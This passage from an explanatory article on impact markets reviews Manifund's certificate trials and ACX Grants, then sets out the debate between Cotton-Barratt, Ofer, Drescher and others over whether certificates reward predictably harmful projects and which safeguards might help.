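Alexander was more troubled by the investors' choices. They put $8,000 into a project to subsidise markets on the betting site Polymarket, which the judges thought added little. On Astral Codex Ten, Chen replied that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the $8,000. Excluding that project, investors had spent about $26,000 on work worth $21,000 to $31,000. Chen's reply makes the round look less wasteful, but it also means that outsiders supplied less of the money.

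Investors also declined to back the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts like a newspaper, at its founder's valuation of $20,000. The founder built it anyway, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grantmaker could have covered the costs.

One reader suggested that funders publish their first impressions of each proposal, which might have warned investors off the Polymarket project. Alexander replied that the previous grants round had attracted 500 proposals, and writing an opinion on each would take longer than judging them the usual way. One reason for having investors was to save that time.

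The other early trials attracted even less investment. Manifund was too late to arrange an official partnership with Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest. Most essayists declined to create certificates, and none of the winners had one. Manifund rated the attempt two out of ten, noting that the essays were already finished, so investing in them no longer funded any work. For the contest run by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, Manifund had expected 50 to 100 entries, but its site lists nine, and no investors took an interest.

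The organisers of the Manifold Community Fund, which supported projects for users of the forecasting site Manifold, made offers every month to shorten investors' wait. Nobody accepted one until the last round, because the early offers covered only work done so far while investors were counting on more. An automated trading system made trading easier, but every price it produced was too high, perhaps because people who thought a project was overvalued couldn't bet against it unless they already owned shares. The overpricing is some evidence for Branwen's concern about prices. According to Manifund, the best projects had received no money in advance, so an ordinary prize would have worked just as well.

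The ACX Grants 2024 market had more promising conditions. Its five funders together gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. Anyone could invest, whereas the mini-grants had admitted only accredited investors, which Chen thought had shut out good judges. Yet only 12 of more than 50 projects raised the minimum they asked for, about $50,000 in all, while Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 others.

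Even that overstates independent demand. When interest proved weak, one donor gave 24 people $500 each to invest, and one of them another $5,000. These investors allocated about $17,000, a third of the money raised. Many enjoyed it and wrote useful comments, but some found the system extremely confusing or disliked being asked to seek a profit. Because Alexander had already taken the strongest applications, we can't tell from the trial how investors would have done with a full choice of projects. The $50,000 also includes only what investors put in, since the funders weren't due to buy until 2025.

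Hypercerts had a small part in these trials. The mini-grants included Devansh Mehta's project to build a hypercert market for investigative journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander admitted that the judges had to predict how an unfinished project would turn out, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. He offered to let the holders wait and sell for up to $10,000 if the project succeeded.

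In hypercert rounds on Gitcoin, donors gave directly to projects and sponsors added matching funds. None of the money repaid an earlier investor, so the sums raised are evidence of demand for funding projects, not for buying certificates from investors. Resellable tokens are now only a planned extra, so the current protocol doesn't depend on attracting investors.

### Manifund's change of mind

At the end of 2023, Manifund still called certificates its most exciting project. It thought retroactive funders were the hardest participants to find, because most donors don't see why they should pay for work already done. A few months later, with five funders signed up, Manifund reported that investors were hard to attract too. It had not found a case where certificates improved funding decisions, and it began to focus more on other programmes.

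In 2026, Manifund offered a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. Manifund now accepts that its plan to prove the idea through small trials failed. People with the skills of a good early-stage investor are scarce, and organising them takes too much effort when little money is at stake. Manifund thinks AI may reduce that effort by making unusual assets easier to price.

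It also argues that many founders would do better to start an ordinary company. Small funders could buy shares, and a large donor could later award the company a prize or buy shares at a higher price. Company law already covers most of the questions about ownership and pay that certificates raise anew. But this doesn't help existing nonprofits, which can't sell shares and do much of the AI safety work that Manifund wants to support.

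Manifund still considers impact markets the best system it knows for coordinating philanthropy at scale. It plans to start with demonstrations using pretend money, which it hopes will persuade donors that its estimates of impact are worth paying for.

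## Do certificates reward harmful projects?

A certificate's price can't fall below zero, because its holder can throw it away whether the project was useless or disastrous. In June 2022, Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who posts as Ofer argued in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that investors might therefore pay for projects that everyone expects to do harm. Drescher had already named this problem the distribution mismatch, and Cotton-Barratt and Ofer think Ryan Carey was probably the first to point it out.

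### How a harmful project can be worth money

A failure that kills people costs the investor the same as one that achieves nothing. An investor who cares only about money will therefore estimate the chance of success and the price a success would fetch, but has no reason to consider how bad a failure would be.

One reader of the critique imagined that Bob starts a project with an even chance of saving one life or killing two people. The average result is a net loss of half a life (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5), so no sensible donor would support it. But if a retroactive funder would pay $100,000 for the life saved, the certificate has an even chance of ending up worth $100,000 or nothing, so it is worth $50,000 today. An investor who buys it for the $30,000 Bob needs can expect to make $20,000, even though the project kills more people than it saves on average.

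Alexander gave a larger example on Astral Codex Ten. A $1 million project has a 75% chance of ridding Senegal of malaria, a benefit worth $5 million, and a 25% chance of giving everyone cancer, a harm valued at $100 million. On average, the project does about $21 million of net harm, yet returns $3.75 million to its investors.

Ofer stressed that a harmful project can attract money in an impact market even if no one thinks it is a good idea. With ordinary grants, a harmful project goes ahead only if at least one funder thinks it is a good idea. That is already a weakness, often called the unilateralist's curse, because when many people could each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether the project happens.

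The critics worried most about efforts to prevent human extinction and to expand the effective altruism movement. Such work can backfire, for instance by publicising dangerous information or intensifying competition between AI companies. Ofer gave the example of publishing a list of the most dangerous virology experiments so that campaigners could try to stop them. It may be impossible to make a fortune from such a list now, but an impact market could make it possible.

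### Short selling and the law

In ordinary markets, people who think an asset is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back later for less. This doesn't help with Bob's project. Someone who sells the certificate short at $50,000 must later buy it back for either nothing or $100,000, and so breaks even on average. Anyone who sells at $40,000 loses $10,000 on average. Short sellers can correct a price that is higher than what funders will pay on average, but $50,000 is exactly that average. An altruist could accept the loss to push the price down, but would in effect be donating money to stop Bob.

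In 2014, a commenter on *Certificates of impact* was more hopeful about short selling. People who disliked a project could short its certificates, or sell certificates for thwarting it, until each side was paying the other to hold back. The commenter was unsure whether this would be stable. The proposal also addresses disagreements about which outcomes are good, but everyone agrees that two deaths are worse than none.

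Another reader of the 2014 post imagined saving the life of someone who turns out to be an axe murderer. The rescuer might have to pay somebody to take the certificate, or might hide it. Christiano agreed that the system "offers no protection against people doing bad things". Even if people paid to get rid of such certificates, he expected the price to be far too low. He left the problem to the law and other existing safeguards.

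The law can probably deal with Bob, whose victims are easy to identify. It is less useful against someone who publishes dangerous information, because publishing it may be legal and any later harm may be hard to trace back to it. A court also can't recover more than the defendant owns.

### Drescher's Impact Attribution Norm

Drescher's main solution is the Impact Attribution Norm, which caps a certificate's value at the lower of the project's ex ante value (what it was expected to achieve) and its ex post value (what it achieved), so that funders don't reward lucky gambles. If Bob succeeds, the ex post value is one life saved, but the ex ante value is still minus half a life, so the certificate is worthless. Investors who expect funders to follow the norm will keep their $30,000 rather than invest it.

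Drescher compares a gamble like Bob's to treating a mild headache with a drug that is 99% likely to kill the patient. The doctor acts wrongly even if the patient survives and the headache goes away. The norm also stops people from running many gambles and selling certificates only for those that succeed. Ten projects like Bob's would, on average, save five people and kill ten. Without the norm, their organiser could sell five certificates for $500,000 and not mention the other projects.

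The critics warned that a crude version of the norm would encourage people to start with a safe project and add a risky one later. Drescher's team, Impact Markets, replied that a certificate covers only the work it describes. In Drescher's example, an activist sells a certificate for handing out leaflets, loses faith in leafleting and blows up a slaughterhouse instead. A funder would point out that the certificate covered only the leafleting.

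Ofer answered that many certificates would be less specific, especially one for founding an organisation. Drescher agreed that organisations were a poor fit and preferred to start with papers, articles and books. Starting with these makes the norm easier to apply, but it excludes much of the work advocates wanted venture capital to fund.

### Will funders follow the norm?

Funders may not know about the norm or care about it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected some funders to follow a simpler rule, such as buying whatever impact they like, and thought simple rules would spread more easily. Drescher's team replied that the norm only formalises what most effective altruists already believe, and that sophisticated funders would need little persuading.

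A funder who accepts the norm may still misapply it, because a success looks more likely in hindsight than it was. Bob's project has a positive expected value for anyone who puts its chance of success above two in three. Suppose a funder sees that it worked and concludes that its chance of success was four in five. The funder's ex ante estimate is then 0.4 lives saved (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2), and the funder could pay $40,000 in good faith. An investor who foresees this mistake will value the certificate at $20,000 from the start. Drescher mentions the economist Phil Trammell's suggestion to run a prediction market on each project from the outset, so that funders can look up what people thought before the result came in, but few small projects would attract enough bets to make this informative.

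The critics also pointed out that a certificate's price depends on the most that any future funder will pay. If investors see a 20% chance that someone will eventually pay $100,000 for Bob's success without asking about the risk, the certificate is worth $10,000 today (0.5 × 0.2 × $100,000), however strictly everyone else follows the norm. If there are ten possible buyers, each with an independent 5% chance of being that careless, the chance of finding at least one is about 40% and the value rises to about $20,000. Having many independent funders therefore makes it easier to finance bad projects as well as good ones.

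The norm still helps in this example, because at $10,000 the certificate no longer covers Bob's $30,000 costs and the project doesn't go ahead. The danger remains for projects that cost little, such as publishing the wrong article, and for those with very large potential rewards. Ofer gave the AI company OpenAI as a hypothetical example. If investors had seen a 10% chance that a future funder would pay $1 billion for its certificates, those certificates would have been worth $100 million, even if everyone had considered founding the company a mistake.

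Impact Markets doubted that many investors would put significant money into a project that the main funders had declared no interest in buying. The trials support this, since investors were scarce even when committed funders were waiting. But Ofer was worried about what would happen if impact markets succeeded and funders were spending billions through them. Betting on an unknown future buyer would then be much more attractive, and small trials can't show how often people would do it.

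### Which projects would the market add?

Ofer also argued from adverse selection, the tendency of an arrangement to attract the worst cases. Suppose donors pledge $10 million to buy certificates in five years. Some projects will go ahead only because of that pledge, and others will lose the grants that the $10 million would have paid for. A funder would have judged each lost project beneficial in advance. No ordinary grantmaker chose to support the new projects, and investors backed them for their chance of a spectacular success. Ofer tentatively concluded that the new projects would do more harm than good on average.

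Defenders usually reply that grantmakers miss good projects as well as declining bad ones. Drescher's team expected investors to come from many countries and professions, to know founders whom no grantmaker had met, and to consider projects too small for a large foundation to assess. Ofer accepted that an efficient market would find some excellent projects this way, but objected that it couldn't reliably separate them from harmful ones, because the price doesn't reflect how bad the failures are.

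Both effects are likely, so it matters why grantmakers passed a project over. Projects that nobody noticed, or that a foundation found slightly too expensive, are no more likely to be dangerous than any others, but projects that several funders rejected as reckless are. Even a small share of reckless projects could do more harm than the rest do good. If a market adds 90 overlooked projects that each do one unit of good and ten reckless ones that each do 20 units of harm on average, the net result is 110 units of harm. For bednets or tutoring, where failures usually just waste money, the good from overlooked projects probably outweighs the harm from reckless ones. Ofer's argument is stronger for work on extinction risks, where Ofer thinks most projects with a real chance of preventing a catastrophe could also cause one. Drescher considered this opinion unusual and could usually see few ways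 for such work to backfire.

### Prizes and limited companies

Impact Markets compared an impact market to a prize contest. Prize committees have long rewarded results without asking whether the attempt was wise, and the team saw no sign that this routinely caused catastrophes. The team added that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already offer a reward for anything, including instructions for growing viruses. Ofer replied that the harm other people can already do is no reason to launch something that might add to it, since someone who uses a convenient new market might never have bothered with a prize on Twitter.

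Austin Chen compared certificates to shares in startups, whose investors also lose no more than their stake. He thought it unfair to demand special safeguards only from a market whose final buyers are at least trying to do good. Another reader noted that lawmakers introduced limited liability despite its risks because people were starting too few ventures, and asked whether the same tradeoff might be worthwhile for charity.

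One answer in the discussion was that startups usually expand if they go well and stop if they don't, and people can sue them for harm. But some charitable projects do lasting damage without growing. The comparison with companies is therefore less reassuring for a single irreversible act than for a service that a charity can expand gradually.

### Curating or closing the market

Drescher's team promised to curate its marketplace "with an iron fist" if risks emerged. The team could hide or delete any certificate, cap values, limit the number of resales and shut down the whole site, which ran on the team's own server. Drescher also wanted to pay people for exposing harmful projects. Short sellers could help, because someone who has bet against a certificate profits by publishing evidence that makes curators reject it.

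Drescher compared keeping harmful projects out of a certificate market to keeping thieves out of a bazaar. The organisers only need to make their bazaar less attractive to thieves than the alternatives. Ofer thought the analogy failed because the distribution mismatch affects well-meaning people too. There may also be no large alternative market until someone makes the idea popular, and a successful curated market could inspire one that nobody controls. Closing a market would not be easy either, because it would wipe out the holdings of people who had spent time and money in good faith.

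Another reader suggested publicly warning funders away from dangerous projects. Ofer replied that people in the movement are reluctant to criticise each other's work, and that a public warning can draw attention to dangerous information. After a long exchange about AI research, the reader wrote that Ofer had changed their mind.

### Collateral and insurance

A commenter called Harsimony proposed making issuers put up collateral, which the funder could destroy if the project turned out to be harmful. In Bob's case, investors expect a profit of $20,000. If they also had an even chance of losing the collateral, collateral above $40,000 would turn that profit into an expected loss. Deposits could start small and rise until harmful projects became rare, although large deposits would also deter good but risky work.

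Somebody would have to set the deposit by predicting each project's harm, a kind of forecasting that certificates should leave to investors. Traders might also move to a rival market that asked for no deposit. Another commenter thought charities and altruistic funders wouldn't follow them, so the rival market would have no final buyers. That is plausible while a few careful funders dominate the field, but less so if many others join.

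Another proposal would require issuers to buy insurance against the full cost of any harm, as judged afterwards by a trusted board. Insurers would then have to forecast the harm. If the board valued each life at $100,000, Bob's insurer would face an even chance of paying $200,000 and would charge at least $100,000. Since the certificate is worth only $50,000, nobody would back the project. Drescher liked the idea, partly because it would give insurers a reason to audit certificates.

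However, Bob would have to buy the policy before starting, when few people yet think about selling their impact. If he could wait until he had succeeded, the risk of deaths would have passed and there would be nothing to insure against. Everyone involved would also have to trust the board. Neither collateral nor insurance can cover the catastrophes that most worry the critics, because no insurer could pay for them. One commenter added that the most optimistic insurer would offer the lowest price. Insurers who underestimate common risks eventually go bankrupt, but those who underestimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe would not be proved wrong until it happened.

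### Paying the market's founders

The founders of an impact market can sell certificates for their own work. They might make a fortune if the market does great good, but they lose little if it does great harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried that this would bias decisions about whether to launch, whom to admit as funders and which certificates to delete. They wanted donors to fund such work only in advance and to commit not to buy its impact afterwards, at least until someone had solved the problem of harmful projects. They also thought nobody should launch a market without broad agreement in the effective altruism community.

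Impact Markets replied that its members wanted financial security, not wealth, and would never enter their own certificates in a contest they judged. They were willing to keep their work on impact markets out of other people's contests. But they opposed a complete ban on entries about impact markets, because they had already accepted some and wanted to keep rewarding people who found solutions to the risks. They offered both critics seats on a curation committee and cancelled plans for a contest in July. On broad agreement, they said they had already launched and didn't know how to measure such agreement.

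Drescher also argued that the founders had no financial reason to build something harmful, because they would receive a windfall if the market became popular and nothing if it didn't. But they would then receive the windfall even if the popular market did harm, which is the critics' point. Paying founders in advance removes this bias and has little downside, since a team can raise ordinary grants for its own salaries while it tests retroactive funding on other projects.

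### What the platforms do, and whether anyone has come to harm

Manifund's description of its certificates contains no rule about harmful projects. The requirement to give profits to charity may keep out people who want to get rich, but an investor who wants a larger charity budget can still gain by backing Bob. For the 2024 market, Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* said funders would value projects based on their descriptions and the founders' updates. Founders have little reason to volunteer evidence of harm, so a funder applying Drescher's norm would have to investigate further.

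Alexander suggested that funders could screen out dangerous projects by considering the risks when deciding what to buy, or that the market could refuse to list the worst proposals. He admitted that both require expert judgement, which certificates were meant to spare donors. But he thought spotting a possible disaster was somewhat easier than predicting success.

The Hypercerts Foundation doesn't let issuers exclude negative effects, so a tree-planting group can't sell its carbon savings while leaving out damage to a river. But a hypercert's price still can't fall below zero, and an issuer whose project goes badly can choose never to create a hypercert for it. In the Gitcoin rounds, according to Gitcoin's *hypercerts for public goods funding*, donors couldn't sell or transfer their shares, so they couldn't profit from resale. The projects could sell their own half once, so founders could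 still profit from taking a risk.

No published account of these trials reports a harmful project. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described mini-grant projects that collapsed, but the losses he mentioned fell on the investors. Manifund's retrospective, *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), also mentions no damage to anyone. This is only weak evidence of safety, because the sums were small, and harm from research or advocacy can take years to appear and can be hard to trace.

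The closest thing to a worrying case was Alexei Turchin's essay on the future of nuclear war, an entry in the contest Drescher's team ran in 2022. One team member thought the essay might give ideas to people who wanted to cause a catastrophe. The team member had not yet studied it closely, but suspected it was the riskiest certificate they had received and possibly also the most valuable.
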